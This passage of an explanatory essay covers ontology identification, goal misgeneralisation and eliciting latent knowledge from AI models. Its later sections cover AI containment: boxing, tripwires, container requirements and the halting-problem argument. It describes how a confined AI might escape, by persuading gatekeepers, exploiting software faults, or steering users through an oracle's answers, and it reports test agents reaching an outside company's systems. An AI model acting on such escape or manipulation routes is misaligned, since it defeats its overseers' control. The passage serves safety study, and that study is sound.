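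The comparison with genes is better evidence for the article's question than for his own. People evolved desires that matched the goal of spreading their genes well in their original surroundings but match it badly now. They never held that goal themselves, so they didn't give it up. The mismatch is a failure to generalise, and it requires no change in anyone's model of the world.

A delivery robot could face either problem. Suppose it has learned what a front door is from photographs of houses, and then has to deliver to a houseboat with a hatch in its roof. Its model of the world is fine, and it only needs someone to tell it whether a hatch counts as a front door. Now suppose its engineers replace its map of streets and buildings with a more accurate model of surfaces and distances, which has no entry for doors. The robot can no longer find even the doors it used to recognize. More photographs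 will help only if it can match what they show to parts of the new model.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes another way a goal can stop fitting the world, in which AI itself changes what a value term means. Developers might train a system to value "transparency", meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once a system can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation may not be true, and the training did not specify which quality mattered. The paper distinguishes this from an ordinary change in the data, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. The distinction seems too sharp, because developers who notice the problem can specify that they meant true explanations and retrain the system, although there is a danger that they will notice late.

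### De Blanc's way of translating a goal

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal with a map from the new model to the old one. For each new state s, the map φ gives a probability to every old state t, which says how far s corresponds to t. The new state's utility is then an average of the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

The map runs from new to old because the agent plans in the new model but has scores only for the old one. To choose the map, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other as well as possible. For every action, a computer makes this check:

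1. Translate a new state into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what the action does.
3. Translate the prediction back into the new model.
4. Measure how far the result is from the new model's own prediction.

It makes the same check starting from the old model and compares what the two models predict the agent will observe. It then adjusts both maps to minimize the total difference.

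De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the last one, then learns that the corridor has five. In the best result from ten runs, the new last square corresponded to the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the end. The middle square had no clear counterpart, with a probability of 0.503 of being the old second square and 0.496 of being the old third. This did no harm, since both old squares were worth nothing. If the goal had been to stand on the third square, the middle square would have been worth about half as much as success.

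A smaller case shows how much can depend on such numbers. Suppose a delivery robot's old map divides a street into two sections, the depot end and the customer's end. A parcel is worth 10 at the customer's end and 0 at the depot end. The new map keeps these two ends but adds a middle section, which has probability p of counting as the customer's end, so a parcel there is worth 10p. The robot can leave the parcel in the middle or give it to an unreliable courier, who is equally likely to take it to either end. Using the courier is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

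| p | Value of the middle | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Courier |
| 0.497 | 4.97 | Courier |
| 0.503 | 5.03 | Leave it in the middle |
| 1 | 10 | Leave it in the middle |

Suppose also that nothing the robot can do or observe distinguishes one end from the other, except that "left" and "right" are reversed. De Blanc's test then gives any map the same score as its mirror image, so p = 0.497 and p = 0.503 do equally well but lead to opposite choices. Setting p to exactly one half would treat both ends alike, but it would still be a decision about what the middle is worth. A person would settle the matter by asking whether the customer can easily collect a parcel from the middle of the street, which neither map shows.

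The method also cannot show that a goal no longer refers to anything real. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so every new state gets a score. In the soul example, the map would probably match the old "saved" states with the new states that behave most like them, such as those with full churches. The AI would then keep filling churches even though souls do not exist.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones. His method works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large models, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

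### Diamonds in an unfamiliar physics

De Blanc's agent at least starts with a model that its programmers understand. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how to find the things a goal mentions inside a model that may use quite different terms. He calls this the ontology identification problem. (Russell and colleagues date the report to 2014, but MIRI released it on 22 January 2015.)

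In his report on value learning, Soares picks a goal that looks easy to define, to leave disputes about human values aside. The agent should make diamond, and its score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Even this goal could fail. Suppose the programmers have an atomic model of physics and write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the agent's first model of the world. The agent then discovers nuclear physics and builds a new model out of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in it, so every outcome scores zero.

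The system keeps acting. Suppose it assigns a 99.9999% probability to the nuclear model and a 0.0001% probability to fundamental carbon atoms being hidden somewhere. It can build a factory that would make 1,000 tonnes of what people call diamond, or follow a strange plan that would make one tonne out of the hidden atoms if they exist.

- Build the factory: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0
- Follow the strange plan: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001

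It follows the strange plan, and its behaviour now depends entirely on a theory that it considers almost certainly false.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties: people may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and they may not know how the agent represents it. A copy of the entry on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, considers an agent that tries to make diamonds but can only believe in universes made of classical atoms. If it saw the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation would be that a gigantic computer made of atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer.

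Soares expects any accurate model to contain something that corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the match may have many borderline cases. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as carbon. *Ontology identification* compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities. More science will not settle such cases, because they depend on what people value. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its idea of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms, it may have trouble identifying them.

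A revolution in physics is a remote concern for most AI systems, but *Ontology identification* predicts that the problem will arise much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. Something similar happens whenever developers train a new neural network, so a tool that locates "diamond" in the old network's internal numbers may not work on the new one.

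### How people keep their values

One objection is that people have been through such changes without losing their values. Physicists, for example, still love their children after learning that people are made of quantum fields. De Blanc suggests finding out how people do this so that designers can copy it.

*Ontology identification* offers a partial explanation. People's desires are tied to ways of representing the world that evolved alongside those desires, such as the way they recognise another person. Learning physics adds a new description without deleting the old one. Some people feel that nothing matters in a universe of "mere atoms", perhaps because they can't find the things they value in the new description. On this account, an agent could keep its goals by maintaining several levels of description at once, as an engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about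 atoms when choosing an alloy. Soares thinks a solution probably requires a better understanding of such layered models.

The objection shows that the problem has solutions, but it gives designers no reason to expect one by default. An agent that simply replaces one model with another no longer has the old description to refer to. People also lose some of their values when their understanding of the world changes, as in the survey's example of Zeus.

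Another objection is that the problem reduces to value learning. A system that is still learning what people want could re-examine its evidence whenever its model improves and work out again what the labels in its training data refer to. Soares considers this promising but far from usable.

In the discussion of *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter and the post's author disagree about whether to study ontology identification separately. The commenter argues that any method good enough to infer people's goals despite their mistakes would also solve ontology identification. The author mostly accepts this, but still thinks a separate solution would help with concrete physical tasks, which don't require a full account of human values.

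The post also shows why a value learner can't ignore the difference between its model and a person's. Suppose a woman walks to a shop because she thinks it is open, and the robot watching her knows that it is closed. If the robot assumes that she shares its model, it must conclude that she likes walking to closed shops. If it instead chooses plans that look good according to her model, it makes no use of what it knows and she doesn't. To use its own knowledge for her goals, it needs a translation like de Blanc's. So ontology identification may well be part of value learning, but that doesn't make it easier.

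### Goals that generalise badly

In 2015 Russell and colleagues wrote that little work existed on how learned concepts generalise. Researchers have since studied this as "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them for the wrong goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives this as one of the main reasons people might need to change an agent's goal after training.

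In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests. They trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful they collected far more than they could use.

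Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar case in the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it lost points by doing so.

In both studies the reward during training was correct, but it did not distinguish "get the coin" from "get to the end", because reaching the end always meant getting the coin. These experiments are relevant to the article's question about concepts more than to de Blanc's question, since the agents' worlds followed the same rules throughout. They also suggest a remedy, varying the training so that an agent can achieve one goal without the other, but this would not help in an ontological crisis.

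*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) supports the premise that capable agents have world models to revise. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts its environment. Doing better, or achieving more complex goals, requires a more accurate model. Someone could extract this model by studying the agent's choices. But the model gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and doesn't specify which states contain a diamond or a happy person.

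### Reading concepts out of a model

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used the diamond to pose a different problem in a report on "eliciting latent knowledge". An AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may know about the theft when the people watching do not, so they train a second program, a "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal activity.

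They can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two kinds of reporter do equally well on those cases. One translates the information inside the AI, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the answer matters most. Choosing the simpler reporter may not help. A contributor to *implications of automated ontology identification*, another forum discussion, points out that translating from a very large and sophisticated AI may take a complicated program, so a strong preference for simplicity could rule out the reporter that translates.

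Alex Mallen and colleagues tested a simple version in 2023. They trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then trained small classifiers called probes to read the right answer from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, on a standard measure of how well a test separates true statements from false ones. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This is encouraging, but people understood all the questions, so the experiment did not test whether a probe can translate a concept that people lack.

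John Wentworth's "natural abstraction hypothesis" offers a reason to expect that such translation is often possible. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that very different minds will tend to arrive at them. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version for two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. A variable is a "natural latent" over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

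- Once you know the variable, one part tells you nothing more about the other.
- You can work out the variable from either part alone.

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 2,000 times. The two parts are the first and second thousand tosses, and the variable is the coin's bias. If you know the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help you predict the second thousand. You can also estimate the bias to within a few percentage points from either half, so it approximately meets both conditions. It would not meet both with only two tosses, because you can learn very little about the bias from one toss.

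*Natural Latents* proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. If a new theory explains everything that links the two halves, its terms must contain enough information to recover the coin's bias. People who state a goal in such terms can therefore expect to be able to translate it into later theories, provided the old theory predicted those parts of the world correctly. Carbon looks like a good candidate, since almost any piece of a diamond shows what the rest is made of, but souls do not, because no observation lets us infer one.

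The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it. It also doesn't show that trained networks use natural latents. *Natural Latents* gives an intuitive argument that they often will, because a system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel does best to keep only the information that links one part of the world to another.

### Do language models share human concepts?

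Language models learn from what people write, so they might pick up human concepts without any special effort. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues tested this with 1,854 everyday objects. They showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million answers. From these they worked out 66 dimensions that explained the models' choices. Many had an obvious meaning, and the objects formed groups much like those in people's judgements.

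Other comparisons found that models and people agree only in part. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The ratings agreed well on abstract qualities, less well on sensory ones such as smell, and worst on those involving bodily movement. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The models sorted items into roughly the same categories as people did, but they matched people poorly on which items were typical, for example that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

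A model's answers can also depend on how people ask. *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method* (2025) asked a model to place music genres on a map of musical features, and the positions were broadly consistent but shifted with the wording of the request. Looking inside a model is also difficult. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), researchers trained a model on text in which they had planted a hidden variable.

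The variable had eight states, and the average internal activity for each state lay on a ring. The ring was not the dominant pattern, possibly because the same states also took part in other patterns the model had learned. The researchers knew exactly what to look for, but nobody would know this for a concept a model had formed by itself.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue more generally that a system can have a world model without understanding things as people do. For an agent's goals, though, human-like understanding matters less than whether the agent picks out the same things that people do. The comparisons suggest that language models mostly do so for familiar objects. This makes the first step of the diamond problem much easier, because a developer can now use the word "diamond" and expect a model to interpret it correctly.

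The comparisons don't cover the radically new contexts that Russell and colleagues asked about, because people have no settled judgements there for a model to match. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring outcome is also more likely than a questionnaire to find the cases where its concept differs from the human one. A contributor to the forum exchange *Do you think we could build a diamond maximizer using those ideas* hopes that research on robust image classifiers will help. If someone alters a picture until such a classifier changes its answer from "cat" to "dog", the picture should look like a dog to people too. Similarly, an agent with an equally robust concept of diamond should make real diamonds.

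Goals written in ordinary language have a practical advantage in an ontological crisis. When a company replaces a model, it can train the new one on the same written principles without translating the old model's internal representation. The new model may still interpret the principles differently, and the developers will notice only if they test it on cases where the two interpretations lead to different actions.

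## Containment, or confining a system that may be unsafe

Developers who can't confirm that a system has the right goal, and can't count on correcting it later, can still try to limit what it affects. Russell and colleagues suggest "containers" only as a fallback, in case researchers haven't solved validity and control. A container matters most for a system that isn't corrigible, since a corrigible one wouldn't try to evade its limits. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* proposes keeping extra safeguards around any potential superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best human minds) while people study and test it, even if validity and control seem solved.

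Russell and colleagues also suggest that if a general container proves too difficult to build, developers might do better to design a particular AI and its container together, so that the container suits the strengths and weaknesses of the design. For example, the engineers of a delivery robot could decide early that its route planner will never need the internet, and the container could then block the connection entirely. If they had already built a planner that looks up traffic reports online, the container would have to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

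Containment is an unusual security problem because the possible attacker is the confined system itself. The system's owners distrust it but still give it data and computing power, and want to use its output.

### Boxes, oracles and gatekeepers

Russell and colleagues cite *Leakproofing the Singularity*, a 2012 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, for the idea of containers. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) credits him with the suggestion that a confined AI should answer only yes or no, which would make it harder for the AI to manipulate people. It also quotes his conclusion that nobody should let such an AI out under any circumstances. Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a paper on controlling an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

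In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted the proposed methods into two classes. "Motivation selection" means giving a system goals that make it safe, and value learning belongs here. "Capability control" means limiting what the system can do, whatever its goals are. It has four main forms:

- Boxing restricts the system's sensors, actions and communication.
- Incentives make it depend on rewards that people control.
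- Stunting gives it inferior hardware or data.
- Tripwires shut it down automatically if it shows signs of danger.

The containment methods in the 2015 article are mostly boxing, with some tripwires. Boxing may fail if the system persuades someone outside to release it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a conversation with a volunteer gatekeeper, who had a financial incentive not to release it. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) reports that he talked his way out and that others later repeated the result. Yudkowsky didn't publish the conversations, and a few games between volunteers can't establish how often persuasion would work, but they do give designers a reason not to rely on a single person's refusal.

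### Four kinds of containment

The survey divides the research into software, psychological and hardware containment, and adds tripwires to detect an escape.

| Kind | What could go wrong | Examples of research |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Faults in the isolating software let the system out | Proving that key components work as intended, and paying testers to look for flaws |
| Psychological | The system manipulates its operators | Screening operators, staging false alarms, and requiring two people for critical decisions |
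| Hardware | A disconnected computer still affects its surroundings physically | Finding countermeasures, including against technology that nobody has invented yet, and disposing of the hardware safely |
| Tripwires | An escape begins and nobody notices | Choosing what should trigger an alarm, such as unexpected memory use, and what should happen next |

Requiring two people to approve a decision helps less than it may seem to, because an argument that convinces one operator may well convince a colleague with the same training. If a system has a 5% chance of persuading each operator, its chance of persuading both is 0.25% if the two outcomes are independent, but could be close to 5% if the same arguments work on both.

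The survey also calls for containers that AI builders would choose to use. Builders should be able to run the same experiments as before, with familiar tools and little loss of speed. The survey suggests making it easier to inspect a system inside the container than outside it, which would give builders a reason to adopt containers even if they weren't worried about an escape.

### Requirements for a container

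James Babcock and colleagues turned these ideas into a list of requirements. "AGI" in their paper's title stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Babcock had contributed questions to the survey, as had Kramár, who had helped draft the 2015 text.

In one thought experiment, an AI as capable as a very clever person has only one goal, which is to get a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. It would treat faults in the game as part of its world and exploit any that raised its score. If one of those faults gave it access to the computer running the game, it might find ways to score still higher, and eventually learn that other computers were running the same game. The example is speculative, but it illustrates why giving an AI a harmless task, unrelated to the outside world, isn't enough to make a test safe.

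Developers run tests to find out whether a system is dangerous, but with a capable enough system the test itself may be dangerous. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container to hold even if the AI turns out to be much more intelligent than anyone expected. They set six requirements:

1. The AI has only the inputs and outputs that its developers intended.
2. It can't alter the logs and debugging information that developers use to study it.
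3. Automatic checks can shut it down, and it can neither remove them nor inspect them in detail.
4. Developers can repeat a test with the same inputs and get the same result.
5. They can restore the hardware to a clean state after a test.
6. Separate tests can't communicate with each other.

Disconnecting the computer from every network helps with the first requirement but does nothing to protect the logs or the hardware. Research on malware is the closest precedent, since security analysts also run programs they distrust. But the requirements differ a good deal, because an analyst can delete a virus after studying it, while AI developers want to keep improving their system and use it.

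No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues thought engineers could build a layered container mostly from existing tools, so that a system that broke through one layer would face another and might set off an alarm. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) adds that boundaries inside the container could keep an AI from disabling the tripwires or learning what they are. It also reports that essentially nobody had worked on preventing an AI from tampering with data or hacking its way to the internet.

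### The cost in usefulness

Babcock and colleagues call containment "light" if it is about as much trouble for developers as using a software library, "medium" if it noticeably slows the AI or its development, and "heavy" if it severely limits either. Yampolskiy's restriction to a few fixed answers is heavy containment. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was enough for AI research in 2016 and was the most that developers were likely to adopt, but that it was probably too little for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

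Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks, but it would not remove the conflict between containing a system and using it. A sealed system with no outputs can't affect anyone, but it is also useless. Once people act on a system's answers, those answers can cause harm even if the system never leaves its container.

Restricting a contained AI to short answers limits its influence less than one might expect. If a transport company asks it whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, a false "yes" could kill the driver. A long enough series of short answers can also convey a detailed plan, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities.

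The conflict is milder when people can check an answer without trusting the system. If a contained planner recommends a new delivery route, its owners can have a driver time it. The conflict is most severe when nobody else can assess the answer or when its effects take years to appear, and people may most want a superintelligent adviser for questions like these.

The survey says that nobody has substantiated the common assumption that oracles are safe. It suggests that an oracle that became superintelligent by improving itself would probably develop a goal of acquiring knowledge, and might then word its answers to get users to carry out experiments for it. This prediction holds only if the oracle has a goal beyond answering the current question. A program that only calculates the answer most likely to be correct has no reason to steer its users, though its owners would need a way to confirm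 that this is all it does.

Containment is easier during testing than in regular use, because developers can work with invented data and don't have to act on the system's answers. But good behaviour in a test proves little if, as Soares warned, a system with harmful goals has a reason to pass. According to the survey, this makes the ability to read a system's beliefs and goals from outside perhaps more important than containment itself.

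### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They define a system as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy requires a procedure that predicts harm, and they argue that none can exist.

They rely on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that used it to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, for example by running forever if it was predicted to finish, so the prediction would be wrong.

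Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect predictor of harm would also solve Turing's problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful step.
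4. Harm's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T finishes.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Harm can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742. Suppose a delivery robot runs this search and drives into a crowd if it finds such a number. To certify that the robot will never do this, Harm would have to settle the conjecture.

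Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system can run any program on any input, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They reject restricting the system to programs that people can analyse, because they think such a system couldn't help with problems as broad as epidemics, poverty and climate change.

The claim became narrower. The 2016 version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, called "such containment" impossible, while the 2021 abstract calls "total containment" impossible. The later version also accepts that approximate methods exist for unsolvable problems, so a checker might at best achieve an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

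### A particular design, and a checker that can refuse

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but developers need to know about the particular program they are working on. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable, even if it is written in a language that can express any program.

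Alfonseca and colleagues' own example supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size for a very simple machine. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2021 the best known program with five internal states was one that stops after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved them all and proved that the known program is the busy beaver. The general problem is still unsolvable, and each larger size may need new ideas, but people can settle particular cases.

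CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligent system has to run arbitrary programs. Designers could build one that doesn't, since even very broad practical problems don't require it. The proof of impossibility wouldn't apply to such a system, but CSER accepts that a real system may still be too complicated to predict in practice.

Another reply is that a checker can let a program run only if it has proved that the program is safe, and refuse all others, so it doesn't have to decide for every program whether it is safe.

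| Checker's result | Harmless programs | Harmful programs |
|---|---|---|
| Proves the program safe | 700 | 0 |
| Proves the program harmful | 0 | 6 |
| Can't decide | 290 | 4 |

If the developers refuse every undecided program, they run no harmful programs but lose 290 harmless ones. If they allow every undecided program, they run all the harmless ones but also four harmful ones. Turing's theorem shows that no checker can always avoid both kinds of mistake, but a checker can still always avoid the dangerous kind. A container that refuses every undecided action fails Alfonseca and colleagues' definition because it blocks some harmless actions, but most people would still say that it contains the system.

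Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same principle to outputs. They assume a "judge", a program that approves or rejects each output, and an AI that always finishes calculating. If the judge rejects an output, the container replaces it with one the judge approves. This avoids checking every possible input in advance, which is infeasible for most systems because even 300-bit inputs give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, cases.

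The filter guarantees only that the judge approves each output. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, which in the 2015 article's terms is a problem of validity. They also warn that the guarantee can fail when a program uses a language model repeatedly as an agent. The agent may never finish, and a judge that examines one output at a time may approve every step of a harmful plan. They suggest forcing the whole system to stop after a limited number of steps, which also limits what it can do. The published version (2025) has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, but halting only makes it possible, in principle, to check whether a system is safe.

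Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that such checks don't cover self-modification. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next modification. Developers could stop the system and check each new version before running it, but the system couldn't work during the checks. If it worked for one day between rewrites and each check took two days, it would be idle two thirds of the time.

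He also notes that refusing every action that lacks a proof prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. These drawbacks make the system less useful, but developers who accept them, or who forbid self-modification altogether, can still contain it.

Gumbau Mezquita's result about testing is more troubling for current practice. Suppose the checker tests version 1 of a system on inputs up to 1, version 2 on inputs up to 2, and so on. The system could pass every test even if each version misbehaves on the first input beyond its tested range. The theorem covers checkers that only observe behaviour on a limited set of inputs. A checker that could also read and understand the program might notice the fault, but observing behaviour is most of what developers can do with today's neural networks.

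### Does security favour the defender?

Russell and colleagues are unsure whether AI will make security easier or harder overall. It may lead to more effective attacks and more complex systems, but it may also help engineers harden systems against attack. "From a cryptographic perspective", they write, defenders seem to have the advantage, which may be a reason to pursue defensive research wholeheartedly.

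In cryptography, the defender has an enormous advantage. Doubling the length of a secret key from 128 to 256 bits takes its owner only a little extra computation, but it multiplies the number of possible keys an attacker would have to search by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If a container's security depended only on mathematics like this, even a very intelligent system might be unable to get out.

Most containers also depend on ordinary software, hardware and people. The defender has to protect every point of contact because an attacker needs only one flaw. Babcock and colleagues noted that in 2016 researchers were still finding flaws in widely used isolation software. Mathematical proofs of correctness can rule out some of these flaws, but they can't prevent an operator from deciding to release the system.

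The owner of a container has advantages that the victim of an ordinary cyberattack lacks. The owner controls the hardware, can record everything the system does, and can switch it off and restart from a clean copy. If a system had to get through three layers, each with an independent 50% chance of raising an alarm, it would get out unnoticed only 12.5% of the time. But developers run many tests, and small risks add up over many runs, just as they do over many rewrites.

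OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents it was testing had reached the real systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The incident counts against relying on the claim about cryptography to predict what will happen in practice, because how strict a container is depends on how much speed and usefulness its owners will give up. It doesn't refute the claim itself, since a determined defender could build a stricter container than developers use for routine tests.

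## How the problems came from MIRI and FHI writing

Much of the material under three of the four long-term headings comes from reports that MIRI had just finished. Under the fourth, security, Russell and colleagues cite nothing from MIRI, and for containers they rely on Yampolskiy and on FHI's Bostrom. The article's references, acknowledgements and wording show how much it owes to the two institutes and what Russell and colleagues changed.

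### Counting the references

The long-term half of the article cites 38 different works.

| Origin | Works | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 8 | Self-trust, decision theory, logical uncertainty, value learning, corrigibility |
| Nick Bostrom (FHI) | 2 | Instrumental subgoals, control, indirect goals |
| Stuart Russell and co-authors | 3 | Limited computing power, inverse reinforcement learning |
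| Max Tegmark | 1 | Generalising human concepts |
| Eric Horvitz, alone or with others | 3 | Limited computing power, the AAAI panel, the Stanford study |
| Joseph Halpern and co-authors | 3 | Costly thinking, game theory |
| Bill Hibbard | 3 | Avoiding unwanted behaviour |
| Other writers, one work each | 15 | Various |

Seven of the eight MIRI works have Nate Soares or Benja Fallenstein as first author. Fallenstein co-wrote the eighth, Patrick LaVictoire's paper on programs that cooperate by proof. Together with Bostrom's two, these are ten of the 38 works, or 26%. None of the ten appears in the short-term half.

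A looser count would add three more and raise the share to 34%. Nik Weaver wrote his paper on self-trust after a MIRI workshop. Stephen Omohundro gave his 2007 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference MIRI ran under its old name. Daniel Hintze's student thesis compares decision theories, including one that MIRI's researchers found promising.

Bostrom's part is larger than a count of cited works suggests, because the long-term half cites his book *Superintelligence* in six places, more than any other work. MIRI's reports matter most where they are the only sources cited, as they are for the definition of corrigibility and the difficulty of writing down human values. In the printed article, a MIRI report is also the only source on uncertainty about logical consequences. The January draft also cited a website on numerical methods there, but Russell and colleagues dropped it before publication.

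The seven works by Soares and Fallenstein are the complete set of papers in a research agenda that MIRI released on 23 December 2014, 19 days before FLI announced the open letter. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists an overview paper and six supporting papers, and the article cites all seven. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a later web page for the collection, dates all six supporting papers to 2015. Russell and colleagues date five of them to 2014, so they may have worked from versions that MIRI had not yet formally released.

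### The agenda and the article compared

The overview paper *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out three challenges. Designers must build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specify beneficial goals, and make sure the agent cooperates while they correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

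Most of their topics reappear in the article, often under plainer names.

| MIRI's agenda | The 2015 article | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection, the Löbian obstacle | Verifying systems that modify themselves | The difficulty stays, but both names disappear from the text |
| Realistic world-models | How agents embedded in their environments should reason | One clause, with ontology identification left out |
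| Decision theory | Correlations between an AI's behaviour and that of other agents | One clause, with counterfactuals left out |
| Logical uncertainty | Uncertainty over the logical consequences of beliefs | One clause |
| Corrigibility | Corrigible systems | The name and the shutdown problem stay |
| Domesticity | "Domestic" goals | One phrase, credited to Bostrom |
| Value learning | Learning or acquiring values at run time | Stays, with inverse reinforcement learning added |

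Some of these changes affect more than the name. In the decision-theory section of the agenda, the open question is what would happen if an agent did something that it will not in fact do. Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and ask what changes if the other player does the same thing only 98% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that treats its choice as evidence about the other player's choice calculates:

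- Cooperate: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96
- Defect: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04

This agent cooperates. Another agent could accept the 98% figure and still defect on the usual grounds that its choice has no physical effect on the other player. Russell and colleagues mention only the correlation, so a reader who did not look up the citations would miss the disagreement about what follows from it.

The research priorities article also keeps little of the discussion of domesticity, reducing it to goals of limited scope. Soares and Fallenstein explain why it is hard to tell an agent to have little effect on the world. An agent can't avoid affecting the physical world, since its own memory chips are physical. Its designers could allow it to use only its own hardware, but they would then have to rule out using the circuit board as a radio, as the evolved oscillator did. Its behaviour also influences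 its programmers, who influence everyone else.

Russell and colleagues also added the generalization of learned concepts, steep discounting, stabilization and experiments on simple systems. They gave a full paragraph to containment, which Soares and Fallenstein mention briefly as research that could prove fruitful.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" does not repeat MIRI's argument for doing theory first. Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing is not enough for a system that may find plans its programmers never imagined. They compare the state of AI with computer chess before anyone understood it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody could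 search the whole tree, but his description made it possible to explain why a practical shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for general intelligence, and they think that where mistakes could kill people "it is crucial that the theory come first".

The article does not require researchers to follow that order. Russell and colleagues ask for theoretical and practical work on corrigibility and containers, and for theoretical and experimental work on concepts. A researcher who thought MIRI's mathematics was a waste of time could still have taken up the practical or experimental work.

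### Sources outside MIRI and FHI

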